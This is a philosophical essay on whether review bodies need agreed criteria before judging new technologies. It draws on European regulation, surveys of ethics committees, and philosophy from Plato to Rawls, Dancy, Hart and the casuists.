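# Whether review bodies need agreed criteria before they judge a new technology

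## What review bodies do and what criteria are

A review body is a group with the authority to approve, delay, restrict or advise on a technology, or on a project that uses one. Universities, governments and companies all run them, and one usually has to agree before a new drug goes on sale or a genetically modified crop is planted in a field. Members can mostly judge familiar technologies by tests developed years ago, but there may be no tests for a new one. People disagree about whether members can judge such a technology soundly without first settling what would make it acceptable.

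Suppose a university's research ethics committee receives a proposal to use a magnetic brain stimulator on healthy volunteers to try to improve their memory. The committee has judged such stimulators before, but as treatments for depression, where it could weigh a small risk of seizures against relief from an illness. *Criteria for ethical review by RECs in emerging technology research* (Seedall, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023), written for TechEthos, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies, reports that committees struggle with such cases because the benefit may be fulfilling an aspiration rather than curing an illness. The researchers still expect an answer, though nobody has settled how large a risk a better memory would justify, or whether the committee should count the unfairness to people who could never afford the device.

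A review body's powers partly determine what happens if its members cannot find a test. Research ethics committees examine the plan of a study before it starts, chiefly to protect the people who take part. The World Medical Association made independent review a requirement in the 1975 version of its Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code for medical research. The law may also require review for clinical drug trials. *Knowledge needs of research ethics committees for the integration of ethics* (Stahl, Aucouturier and colleagues, 2025) shows that committees' powers vary a good deal outside medicine. Norway's national committees for non-medical research only give advice, and researchers assess their own projects and ask for guidance if they think they need it. The University of Twente in the Netherlands has four committees for different fields, and a central committee above them that takes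 the controversial proposals and hears objections to the others' recommendations. Few European committees have the legal mandate or the staff to follow up a study once it is under way, according to *Ethical Challenges of New Technologies and Insights from Research Ethics Experts* (Lukaševičienė, Aliukonis and colleagues, 2026).

National advisory boards, such as bioethics councils, take positions on whole subjects (human gene editing, research on embryos) and often have no power to approve a project. Licensing authorities have much more power. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), nobody may release a genetically modified organism into the environment without the consent of the national authority, which should consent only once it is confident that the release will be safe. Some companies have their own board to decide whether to release a product, as AI developers do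 for their models. A company board can stop a product without legal authority, but it answers mainly to the firm that hopes to sell it.

An advisory board whose members cannot agree on criteria can publish both views and leave the choice to a minister. A licensing authority cannot avoid the decision this way, because the product stays off the market until the authority approves it, so delay has the same effect as refusal. If a technology does not need approval, a review body that waits for criteria allows it to go ahead.

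### Four things to agree on beforehand

People who ask for "criteria" may have any of four things in mind. A new drug to prevent strokes shows how they differ.

An ethical framework is a set of values and principles that people use to derive and defend criteria. Medicine has had one for decades. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to experiments on concentration camp prisoners, set out ten points, including voluntary consent and the reduction of harm. In 1979 the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles that many committees still use: respect people's autonomy, do good, avoid harm, and share benefits and burdens justly. A regulator can use these principles to work out what sort of reason to look for when deciding whether to license the stroke drug, but they don't settle the decision.

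A criterion is a feature that counts for or against approval in every case where it is present. When a regulator reviews a drug, for example, preventing strokes counts for approval and damaging the liver counts against it. A criterion still counts when others outweigh it, so liver damage remains a reason against a drug that the regulator approves because it saves many lives.

A threshold is the level on a criterion at which the decision changes, and it is of little use without a test that measures the level. To take invented figures, the regulator might require that the drug prevent a fifth of strokes in a randomised trial and cause serious liver injury in fewer than one patient in 10,000. The choice of threshold also determines how much evidence an applicant has to gather. If the true rate of liver injury were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no injury among *n* patients would be (1 −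 1/10,000)^*n*, which falls to 5% only when *n* is about 30,000. So the company would have to treat about 30,000 people without a single injury before anyone could claim, with the usual 95% confidence, that the drug meets the second threshold.

The procedure covers the rest: who sits on the body, what documents the company submits, how large a majority is needed for approval, and who hears an appeal.

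A body can have some of the four without the others. The European Union's directive of 2001 has a framework (precaution), a detailed procedure and a common method for assessing risks, but it defines the acceptable level of risk only by the word "safe", and the authority decides what that means as it applies it. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) goes further. It covers gene-edited plants with no genetic material from species they could not cross with. If such a plant could also have arisen in nature or by conventional breeding, it is fully exempt from the law on genetically modified organisms. Authorities must check this before release against "criteria of equivalence", which include upper limits on the size of each genetic change, on the number of changes in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and on the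 total number of changes in the plant. The limit on the total rises with the number of copies of the genome the plant carries. Plants intended to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide are disqualified regardless of the number of changes. The rules apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, so legislators have fixed the criteria, thresholds and procedure before the first application.

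### What ethics committees say they lack

By contrast, research ethics committees facing new technologies mostly have a framework and a procedure, but complain about what should lie between the two.

In early 2024, Lukaševičienė and colleagues surveyed 187 European ethics experts about what hinders good oversight in four fields: AI in health care, extended reality (virtual and augmented environments), biobanks and genome editing. For AI in health care, 59% of those who answered named a lack of scientific or technical understanding, 46% a lack of specific guidelines and 41% a lack of training. For extended reality, the most common answer was a lack of specific guidelines, at 49%. Fewer named a lack of guidelines for genome editing, with 38% doing so for edits that a patient cannot pass on and 33% for edits that descendants would inherit.

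Seedall and colleagues collected the many guidelines that committee members use and found two groups, neither well suited to reviewing new technologies. Guidance written for committees covers the consent and safety of participants in medical research, while guidance on new technologies is written for policymakers or researchers and gives a committee little that it can apply to a proposal. They trace part of the problem to the framework. Medical research ethics rests on the assumption that the research is worth doing, so the committee need only protect the participants. That assumption is fair for a stroke drug but much less so for climate engineering, where a study may put no participant at risk and still help to bring about a technology that alters the weather of other countries. In their survey, 82.1% of respondents thought that committees should consider effects on society, and 52.6% thought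 that committees lack the resources, expertise and training to deal with the risks of new technologies. Only 39 of the roughly 500 people who received the invitation answered, and fewer than a tenth of those 39 had ever reviewed a climate project, so these percentages are only an indication.

Stahl and colleagues ran the largest of the European surveys in late 2022, with 261 committee members and other experts responding. It asked about training, although people sometimes cite surveys of this kind as evidence that committees want criteria. Far more respondents wanted training on broad applications, such as AI in health care (111), than on particular techniques, such as machine learning (23). Stahl and colleagues also doubt that the ethical problems are as new as the technologies. They point out that the concerns people have raised about ChatGPT were all predictable from earlier experience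 with information technology. If they are right, a committee may already have most of the criteria it needs, such as privacy and autonomy, but lack the technical knowledge to see where a proposal violates them.

Lukaševičienė and colleagues go further, arguing that committees without specific guidelines improvise and take "ad hoc decisions" that are inconsistent and of lower quality. This is plausible, but their survey could not establish it, because respondents only ticked the factors that hinder them, and nobody compared the decisions of committees that had guidelines with those of committees that did not. The respondents seem to have been less worried. In genome editing, where a third or more complained of missing guidelines, 59% still rated the existing oversight as sufficient and only about one in seven as insufficient. The share who rated it sufficient was lower for AI in health and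 for extended reality, at 41%.

### Two meanings of "case by case"

An ad hoc judgement is a decision on one case that doesn't rely on criteria stated beforehand. For example, a committee discusses a memory stimulator and votes on it, then does the same for another device the next month without using anything from the first decision. This is one thing people mean by deciding case by case.

In European law, "case-by-case" evaluation of genetically modified organisms means a separate decision on each case under criteria common to all of them. The 2001 directive has a recital on the need for "harmonised procedures and criteria for the case-by-case evaluation" of the risks. Its Article 4 requires governments to ensure that the effects of possible gene transfer are assessed accurately in each case, by a common method that takes account of the organism and the environment that receives it. A modified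 maize plant and a modified salmon need different studies, and the same maize may be harmless in one country and troublesome in another where it has wild relatives, but the assessor asks the same questions about each.

Much of the dispute over prior criteria comes from confusing individual assessment, which means examining each case separately, with ad hoc judgement, which means deciding without agreed criteria. A scientist who insists that gene therapies differ too much for anything but case-by-case review is usually asking for individual assessment, which prior criteria allow. A critic hears a request for ad hoc judgement and objects that it would be arbitrary. Others make the reverse mistake when they show that each case needs separate examination and conclude that common criteria are useless. Even under the 2026 regulation, which sets numerical limits, an authority has to examine each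 plant, although it may do little more than check the plant against a list.

An applicant refused under individual assessment can argue that the body misread the facts or misapplied the criterion. After an ad hoc judgement she has no criterion to appeal to, because the refusal rests only on the members' opinion of her project.

### The argument for agreeing on criteria first

The case for prior criteria runs as follows.

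1. A verdict on a technology is justified only if it rests on reasons that would hold for every like case.
2. Reasons that hold for every like case are criteria.
3. If a body chooses its criteria while it is judging, its members can fit them to the verdict they already want.
4. Therefore a body must agree on its criteria before it judges.
5. Therefore a body without agreed criteria can only judge ad hoc.

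If the committee refuses the stimulator because healthy people should not run a medical risk without a medical benefit to themselves, the first premise commits its members to refusing other proposals that involve such a risk. Early drug trials are an awkward example, because healthy volunteers take substances that few or no people have taken before. The committee must either stop approving those trials or explain how the stimulator differs, perhaps by saying that a drug trial may lead to a treatment for the sick. By the second premise, any such explanation is a criterion. The third premise concerns temptation. Members who admire the applicants may decide that the volunteers' free consent settles the matter, then give consent little weight a month later when they distrust the applicants.

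The first two premises describe what a good reason is like, but not when anyone has to state it. A committee might discover its criterion during its first case and apply it from then on. The word "before" in step 4 therefore depends only on the third premise, which is a claim about how people behave and how far a body can restrain them by other means. Step 5 also depends on the assumption that ad hoc judgement is the only alternative to agreed criteria. Courts often decide a new case by comparing it with earlier ones, and if they can do this without a stated criterion, step 5 is false.

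How much the argument has to prove also depends on what "need" means in the claim that review bodies need agreed criteria. It may mean that no judgement is possible without them, and that an apparent verdict is only a preference. This is the strongest reading, and one clear example of a sound verdict reached without prior criteria would refute it. It may instead mean that no judgement is reliable without them, because two committees given the same proposal would too often disagree, or the same committee would too often be wrong. This is a matter of degree that only evidence about actual committees can settle. A third reading is that judgements need agreed criteria to be legitimate. The following sections test the premises and each of these readings separately.

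On that last reading, people subject to a verdict have no good reason to accept it unless the body told them beforehand what would count. If a researcher first learns from the refusal letter that the committee held social inequality against her project, she had no chance to design it differently. She would have grounds for complaint even if the committee were right about inequality and had decided every other case correctly. Announcing a test in advance also does not make it a good test. A regulator could publish a threshold for liver damage that is too lenient, apply it equally to every company, and license a drug that harms people.

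## Whether a sound judgement needs a prior criterion

The idea that nobody can judge a case without a criterion is at least as old as Socrates. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, an expert on religion who has come to court to prosecute his own father for murder. A labourer on the family's farm had killed a servant in a drunken quarrel. The father tied the labourer up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to Athens to ask a diviner what to do. The labourer died of cold and hunger before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father, particularly over the death of a killer, but Euthyphro is certain that he is doing the pious thing.

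In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro what piety is. Euthyphro offers the prosecution of his own father as an example, but Socrates wants to know what all pious acts share, "a standard to which I may look" and by which he could measure anybody's actions. He says that people can settle a disagreement about number by doing a sum and one about weight by using a scale, but that they have no such instrument for disagreements about justice and so end up as enemies. He also observes that people in court argue about who is guilty, but never that the guilty should go free. Members of a review body are in much the same position, since they all agree that they should refuse an unsafe technology but disagree about whether the one in front of them is unsafe.

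Euthyphro then proposes that pious acts are the ones the gods love. But the gods disagree, so the same act could be both pious and impious, and he changes the definition to acts that all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love these acts because they are pious. Euthyphro agrees, so he still hasn't explained what makes them pious. A committee would make the same mistake if it defined an acceptable risk as one that all its members will accept. Requiring unanimity may be sensible, but it gives the members no guidance on what to look for in a proposal.

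### Recognising what one cannot define

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach attacked Socrates's demand for a criterion, in a passage that *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2020) quotes. Geach thought Socrates was committed to claiming both that nobody knows a term applies to something unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that examples don't help in finding the criterion. Anyone who accepts both claims has no way to begin looking for one. Geach objected that we "know heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use. Most people can tell a joke from an insult, for instance, but would struggle to define either.

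In medical ethics, for example, the Nuremberg Code came from the judgment that convicted the camp doctors, and nobody had needed it to see that freezing prisoners to death was wrong. The judges already had a criterion of sorts, since the charges included murder. But the law of murder gives little guidance on what makes an experiment on a willing patient acceptable, and the court worked that out while considering the camp experiments.

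Wolfsdorf reports that Gregory Vlastos, John Beversluis and Gerasimos Santas defend Socrates by reading him as requiring a definition only in disputed cases, such as a son's prosecution of his father. On this reading, people know the ordinary cases without one. Wolfsdorf doubts that Plato meant this. In the dialogue *Hippias Major*, Socrates reproaches himself for making an everyday judgement, that parts of speeches are beautiful, when he cannot say what beauty is. The dialogues also overturn judgements that seemed safe. Most Greeks would have given harming an enemy as a plain example of justice, but Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone.

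Whichever of them is right about Plato, the modest claim is the more serious one for review bodies, because a new technology is nearly always a disputed case, and being sure about settled cases such as aspirin helps a committee very little. But Socrates thought knowledge required a definition, and he set a very high standard for knowledge. Wolfsdorf notes that in the *Crito* Socrates firmly believes it would be unjust to escape from prison, but doesn't claim to know it. He stays and dies because of that belief. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) similarly defends Plato, arguing that what Geach called a fallacy follows innocently from Plato's theory of knowledge. No licensing authority knows, in this strict sense, that a drug is safe. It needs a belief supported well enough to act on, and even if Socrates is right about knowledge, people could have such beliefs about disputed cases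 before they had a definition.

Geach conceded to Socrates that if two people agree on neither examples nor a criterion, they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by a word, and their discussion will get nowhere except by luck. So a committee needs to agree on examples or a criterion, and on his view either is enough to start from.

### The problem of the criterion

People can agree on their examples and all be wrong about them. This creates a difficulty that ancient sceptics called "the wheel", and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm spent much of his career on it. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) describes it in terms of beliefs. We need a good method to separate true beliefs from false ones. But to find out whether a method is good, we have to check whether it picks out the true beliefs, and we can't do that unless we already know which ones they are. Using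 another method to choose among methods raises the same difficulty again.

Chisholm compares sorting good beliefs from bad to sorting apples. Apples are easy to sort because we already know how a bad one looks and tastes, but nobody has given us the equivalent for beliefs. He separates two questions, "What do we know?" and "How are we to decide whether we know?", and answering either seems to require answering the other first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* cites a moral version by Michael DePaul, who asks which of our actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. A review body would ask which technologies are acceptable and how it can tell. Its members can test a proposed criterion by checking whether it approves the right projects, but they must already have some idea which projects those are.

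Chisholm thinks there are three possible answers. One, which he calls methodism, is to begin with a criterion and accept whatever follows from it. John Locke and David Hume were methodists because they began from the principle that knowledge of the world must come from sense experience. Chisholm objects that such a principle is very broad and that its supporters give no reason for adopting it. He adds that it rules out real knowledge along with mistaken beliefs. Hume's version left him unable to say that he knew of any physical objects, let alone other people.

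A committee that adopted a criterion first and didn't question it further would run the same risk. Suppose it decides that surgeons may never operate on a person who will gain no medical benefit. This careful-sounding rule forbids living kidney donation, in which a surgeon removes a healthy person's kidney to save someone else. Members who go only by the criterion can't tell that it has led them to a wrong judgement, and they stop being methodists if they reject it because of the kidney donors.

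A particularist, in Chisholm's terms, starts with particular things we know and then works out criteria that fit them. G. E. Moore, for example, said that he knew very well that this was a hand, and he rejected any theory that implied otherwise. Chisholm is also a particularist. The weakness of this position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the starting cases are unsupported assumptions. Once the particularist gives reasons for them, she is relying on something other than the cases. On a committee, one member may be certain that kidney donation is admirable and another equally certain that it is mutilation, and neither can persuade the other by insisting.

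The sceptic concludes that nobody can answer either question, since each must be answered before the other. He cannot support his assumption that neither can be answered on its own. An advisory board might be able to accept his conclusion, but a licensing authority that suspends judgement has in effect refused the licence.

Chisholm admits that he can deal with the problem "only by begging the question", and his case for starting with particulars is that we do, after all, know many things. Critics have found this weak. Still, if he is right, a review body's criterion that nobody has checked against cases is at least as much of an assumption as a judgement that nobody has derived from a criterion. People who ask for criteria first sometimes suggest otherwise, writing as if criteria were firm and judgements on cases were shaky.

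He trusts the senses and memory unless something about a particular occasion, such as having been drugged, gives a reason to doubt them. A committee could likewise rely on its members' firm judgements unless it has a specific reason for doubt, such as a member owning shares in the company that is applying.

### Correcting principles and cases against each other

John Rawls proposed a method that gives neither principles nor judgements automatic priority. He called it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels later developed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method starts from considered judgements, which are those a person makes when she is well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose by the result. She then looks for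 principles that would account for these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them, and she continues until they agree.

Suppose the committee reviewing the memory stimulator starts with the principle that a person may run a medical risk only if she stands to gain medically from it. Its members are also confident that a healthy woman may give her sister a kidney, fairly confident that an adult may have cosmetic surgery on a nose that works well, and inclined, without much confidence, to refuse the stimulator. The principle supports refusing the stimulator but conflicts with their views on the kidney and the nose. They could decide that kidney donation is wrong to save the principle, but they are surer that the donation is acceptable than they are of the principle. So they revise the principle to say that a person may run a medical risk if she consents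 freely and the risk is small in proportion to the benefit, whether that benefit is to health or to something else she values, and whether it goes to her or to somebody else.

Now that the members have revised their principle because of the kidney donor, they can no longer refuse the stimulator study simply because the volunteers are healthy. If the risk of a seizure is low enough and the volunteers consent freely, the members must either approve the study or find something that distinguishes it from cosmetic surgery. If they find nothing, they give up their inclination to refuse, which was the weakest of their three views, and approve the study. They did not have the final criterion when they began, but they have not simply decided as they liked, because they must now apply the same principle to the next device.

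So far this is what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium, which only fits principles to the judgements people already hold. Rawls and Daniels preferred a wide equilibrium, in which the members also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other fields. For instance, a psychologist might show them that students feel they have to use such a device once their classmates do, so their consent is less free than it looks. That finding could lead the members to return to the refusal for a better reason.

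To prevent circular arguments, Daniels added the condition that the background theories must draw on judgements other than those the principle is supposed to explain. For example, a member might argue that the committee should refuse the stimulator because medicine exists only to cure illness. If she holds this view of medicine only because she dislikes enhancing healthy people, she has repeated the dislike without supporting it.

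#### Whether the method only tidies up prejudice

The usual objection is that prejudices can be coherent and still be prejudices. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had shown why the beliefs a person holds most confidently at the outset should be the most credible, and a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. A committee of surgeons might make all its views on surgery coherent without ever doubting that surgery is the right treatment. Experimental evidence also supports the objection. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' answers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

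Defenders reply that this criticism applies mostly to the narrow version. In the wide version, people may revise or abandon any judgement, including the ones they started with, and a theory about the origin of a prejudice can lead them to do so. Defenders also point out that the critic can't easily remove the prejudices beforehand, because she would need a moral criterion for recognising bad judgements and would then have to defend that criterion.

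The reply seems right, but it depends on somebody raising the theory that exposes the prejudice. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument, and a committee that meets for an afternoon will consider very few. Learning about order effects may not eliminate them, but a chair who knows about them can at least have members read the proposals in different orders.

It is also unclear whether the method escapes Chisholm's wheel. It begins with beliefs about cases and beliefs about criteria, so a complete sceptic can object that it assumes answers to both questions. Using the method to conclude that it is a good method is also circular, and philosophers disagree about whether such circularity is harmful. Andrew Cling, who once defended an answer of this sort, later turned to scepticism, and DePaul came to accept Chisholm's view that every answer begs the question, according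 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A review body can probably tolerate that, because it has to justify its verdicts to applicants and the public, who share many of its starting points. A committee that fixed its criteria in advance would have no better answer for the complete sceptic.

### Features that count for one act and against another

Rawls and Daniels still expected people to arrive at principles. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that good moral judgement does not depend on having any. Like Chisholm's, his position is called particularism, but it concerns moral reasons rather than where to begin an inquiry. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person could do without and that might even lead her into error.

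His main argument is that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark is funny is normally a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. The same applies to features of technologies. A permanent effect counts in favour of a vaccine but against an experimental brain implant. Being usable without training is an advantage in a defibrillator on a station wall but a drawback in a machine that could make nerve gas.

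If Dancy is right about every feature, no feature counts the same way wherever it occurs, and there are no criteria in that sense. Some philosophers, including W. D. Ross in 1930, have taken a position in between. Ross held that keeping a promise or showing gratitude always counts in favour of an act, but that there is no formula for deciding which consideration should win when they conflict. A committee that followed Ross would have criteria but no method for combining them.

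Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied to Dancy in 2005 that his argument proves less than he thinks. Reasons may change with the context in a regular way, in which case we can write the context into the principle. For example, permanence counts in favour of a treatment if the patient will want the effect for life and doctors already know that it is safe; otherwise it counts against the treatment. They point out that Kant, who believed in moral principles, thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the act is consistent with the moral law. Dancy has answered that if reasons vary as he says, any principle that fit them all would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge think that whether it would be an accident depends on what goodness is, and that we cannot settle that by looking at how reasons vary.

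McKeever and Ridge seem to have the stronger argument here, at least for a review body. A criterion with conditions attached is still a criterion, and regulators write them all the time. But their reply shows only that such a list of conditions is possible, not that anyone could write it before seeing the cases. Someone who had reviewed only vaccines might well list permanence as an unqualified advantage and discover the exception when the first implant came up for review.

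Particularists need to explain how people judge well without principles, and many of them compare such judgement to perception or to a skill. John McDowell, for example, describes the virtuous person as one who sees situations in a certain way. His opponents note that people also hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to say why, although grammar has rules. An experienced reviewer who simply sees that a proposal is wrong may likewise be following a criterion that she has never put into words.

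McKeever and Ridge argue that nobody could judge reliably across a full range of new situations unless moral reasons followed a pattern that we could in principle state. Uri Leibowitz, who is more sympathetic to particularism, avoids this conclusion by allowing that moral skill may fail in entirely new circumstances. That is a problem for a committee that reviews new technologies, because its skilled members would be least reliable on the proposals for which it most needs them.

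Brad Hooker raised a different objection in a 2000 essay. He argued that we need to be able to predict how people will behave before we can trust them, and that it is hard to predict someone who admits that any consideration might count either way next time. Few people would make a long-term agreement with a stranger if all they knew about him was that he kept promises only when he judged that the particular case called for it. Dancy replies that people can be predictable without principles. That is true of old friends, whose judgement we have watched for years. But an applicant has usually never met the members of a research ethics committee and cannot watch them deliberate, so Hooker's objection has more force there than in private life. The objection concerns whether others can rely on a judgement, however, and a judgement they cannot rely on may still be sound.

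### Why criteria do not remove judgement

Even with good criteria, a committee still has to use judgement, for a reason Immanuel Kant gave in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Anyone applying a rule must decide whether the case falls under it. If they used a second rule to decide that, they would have to decide whether the second rule applied, and so on without end, so at some point they must judge without a rule. Kant thought that people could improve this ability by practice but could not learn it from instructions, and he remarked that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

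The regress starts as soon as the regulator applies its limit on serious liver injury from the stroke drug. Suppose one patient in the trial turns yellow for a week and recovers, and the regulator has to decide whether her injury was serious. It could add that an injury is serious if it puts the patient in hospital, but this patient spent a night there only because she lived too far away to come back for a blood test in the morning. The regulator could add a rule about overnight stays, but the next patient would raise some other difficulty. In practice, a doctor looks at the records and decides whether the injury was serious.

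In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write a series by adding two each time. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil could misunderstand each explanation just as he misunderstood the rule. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule cannot always mean interpreting it. People must also be able to grasp a rule in a way that shows in how they apply it from case to case, so they need to agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions. If he is right, two committees could adopt identically worded criteria and still not share criteria, because their members had learned to apply the words differently.

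Rules still settle some cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is much less clear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart said that general words have an "open texture", a term he took from Friedrich Waismann. He meant that they have a core of settled cases with an area of doubt around it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he traced the doubt to two limits on the people who make rules. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aim is also partly unsettled. Someone who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet, and was thinking of cars, never decided how much quiet to give up for children with electric toys. When the toy car appears, an official has to make that choice, and his decision makes the rule more definite.

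Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic on this point, argued that even the settled core of a rule depends on the rule's purpose. He asked whether Hart's rule against vehicles in a park would keep out a working army truck that some patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to say that the rule was meant for it. Hart could accept that this unusual case is a problem and still insist that people usually don't need to think about the rule's purpose to stop a van at the gate.

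New technologies fairly often fall in the area of doubt. European law, for example, defines a medical device by the medical purpose its maker intends. A brain stimulator sold to healthy people to sharpen their memory has no such purpose, although it does the same thing to the brain as one sold to treat depression. In 2017 legislators extended the law to a list of products without a medical purpose, including brain stimulators. Before that, an official who applied the definition exactly as written would have left the device out, whatever its risks.

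### Which premises survive

The regress of rules is the clearest refutation of the claim that every judgement needs a criterion. If the claim were true, judging that a criterion applies would need a further criterion, and so on without end, so nobody could ever apply one. Geach's examples of people who recognise things they can't define also count against the claim, but a critic can reply that these people have a criterion they haven't noticed. The same reply fails against the regress, because it would require an unnoticed criterion at every step of an endless series.

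The argument for prior criteria starts from a sound premise, that a justified verdict rests on reasons that would hold for every like case. Particularists and their opponents mostly agree that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. A committee that approves one device and refuses another must therefore explain to the second applicant how the two differ, even if its members need some time to identify the difference.

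The second premise, that such reasons are criteria, is true only if amended. A reason may hold for every like case even if none of its features counts the same way in every case, because what makes the cases alike may be a long list of conditions. McKeever and Ridge show that a criterion can include such conditions. A committee may not know them all until it has seen the cases that reveal them.

The philosophy doesn't settle the third premise, that members who choose their criteria while judging can fit them to the verdict they want. Reflective equilibrium makes this danger more obvious, because it allows people to revise a principle in the middle of a case, and an honest revision may look just like a convenient one from outside. The difference shows later, in whether the members apply the revised principle to an applicant they like less. The claim that criteria must be agreed before judging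 therefore still needs evidence about committees.

The last step, that a body without agreed criteria can only judge ad hoc, does not follow. Geach allowed that people may begin from agreed examples instead. A committee whose members all accept kidney donation and all reject the camp experiments can reason from those cases before it has written down any criteria. How much it can judge this way depends on whether its members can say, without a criterion, which example a new case resembles.

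## Deciding by comparison with earlier cases

Medieval priests had to decide how much penance a sinner should do, and general rules often left them in doubt. A man who took bread for his hungry children had stolen, but few priests would have treated him like a highway robber. The theologians who advised them compared each case with others they had already settled. This method, called casuistry, later got a bad name for excusing too much. The American ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They held that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising clear examples of right and wrong, such as an act of cruelty, which even a small child "knows at a glance". If they are right, a review body could judge a new technology by reasoning from such examples.

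### From a clear case to a doubtful one

The old casuists left no account of their method, so Jonsen and Toulmin reconstructed it from the casuists' verdicts. Braunack-Mayer (2001), in *Casuistry as bioethical method*, notes that Jonsen changed the order of the steps from one paper to the next, but the main steps stay the same. A casuist describes the case in detail and identifies the maxims at stake, which are short rules such as "people have a right to take their own risks". She then looks for a paradigm case, in which the facts are clear, the maxim plainly applies and almost nobody would dispute the verdict. She lists the differences between the paradigm and the new case and asks which matter. If none do, she gives the same verdict. Otherwise, she considers whether the differences are large enough to change it.

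John Arras, in *Principles and Particularity* (1994), applies the method to a nursing home whose medical director wants to find out why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse food. The patients can no longer give informed consent. The paradigm case is the Nazi doctors' freezing experiments on prisoners, which everyone condemns and which taught people to insist on consent. But the Nazi doctors meant to kill their captives, whereas the director wants to film patients at meals in a regulated home, with their families' consent and an ethics committee overseeing the study. A casuist may conclude that these differences justify approving the study without the patients' own consent, and she can do so without deciding how much consent matters in general.

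Casuists also arrange cases in order, starting from the paradigm. *Casuistry* (Tallmon, 2001) describes Jonsen's series of cases on ending life support. The first is a patient whose brain has died, and nearly everyone agrees that doctors have no duty to go on treating a dead body. Next come patients in a persistent vegetative state, and then patients whose mental powers have merely declined. Agreement weakens with each step. This seriously limits the method's use to a review body, because a new technology may be far from any case its members have settled.

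### The commissioners who agreed on their verdicts

Jonsen and Toulmin's best-known evidence that people reason this way comes from their own work in the 1970s. Jonsen was one of the eleven members of the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, and Toulmin was on its staff. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes Toulmin's recollection that the commissioners usually agreed even on detailed recommendations, but that "they could not agree why they agreed about it". When they asked which principles justified a recommendation, the Catholics and the humanists each cited their own.

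The Commission is now best known for the three principles in the Belmont Report (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), which American review boards still use. But the report comes last in the US health department's list of the Commission's work, *Related Historical Documents from the National Commission*. Before it, the Commission had reported on research on fetuses (July 1975), prisoners (October 1976), psychosurgery and children (both 1977), and people in mental institutions (February 1978).

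That order makes the principles look more like an afterthought than they were. According to its covering letter, *The Belmont Report* (1978) of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects grew out of a four-day meeting in February 1976, when the commissioners had finished their work on fetuses but none of the other reports just mentioned. By the end of the meeting, they may have had little more than names for the three principles. Tom Beauchamp, whom the Commission hired to draft the report, recalled in an interview published by HHS, the US health department, that he asked the staff director what the principles meant. The director said he wasn't sure, and wasn't sure the Commission was either, so it was Beauchamp's job to find out. But Beauchamp has also written that the Commission struggled with principles throughout its existence, from 1974 to 1978. The commissioners seem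 to have worked out their principles and recommendations at the same time, which is closer to Rawls's reflective equilibrium than to reasoning from cases alone.

Braunack-Mayer doubts that the story is good evidence of how people in general reason. The commissioners were an unusual group, with long experience in medicine, law, philosophy and theology, and readers know what Jonsen and Toulmin saw them doing but not what the others thought they were doing. Their "cases" were also rather broad. A recommendation on research with prisoners covers thousands of possible studies, so people who agree on it have already agreed on something very like a criterion.

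Her own evidence is more modest. In 1993 she interviewed 15 family doctors in South Australia about ethical problems in their work, and 13 of the recordings were good enough to analyse. The doctors did compare their current problems with stories about earlier patients, but they often had no clear paradigm case, only other difficult ones. A committee in that position has plenty of experience but cannot use it to determine which of its earlier decisions were right.

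### What makes two cases alike

Arras's more basic objection is that a casuist has to choose a paradigm before she can compare a case with it, and any two cases resemble each other in some respect. The memory stimulator resembles a treatment for depression, but it also resembles cosmetic surgery and a drug that students take to gain an advantage in an exam. A committee that starts from the treatment will ask about seizures, while one that starts from the exam drug will ask about fairness. Arras mocks the idea that people could choose a paradigm by "immaculate perception", simply by looking at the case. They need some view of which features are morally relevant, even if they have never stated it.

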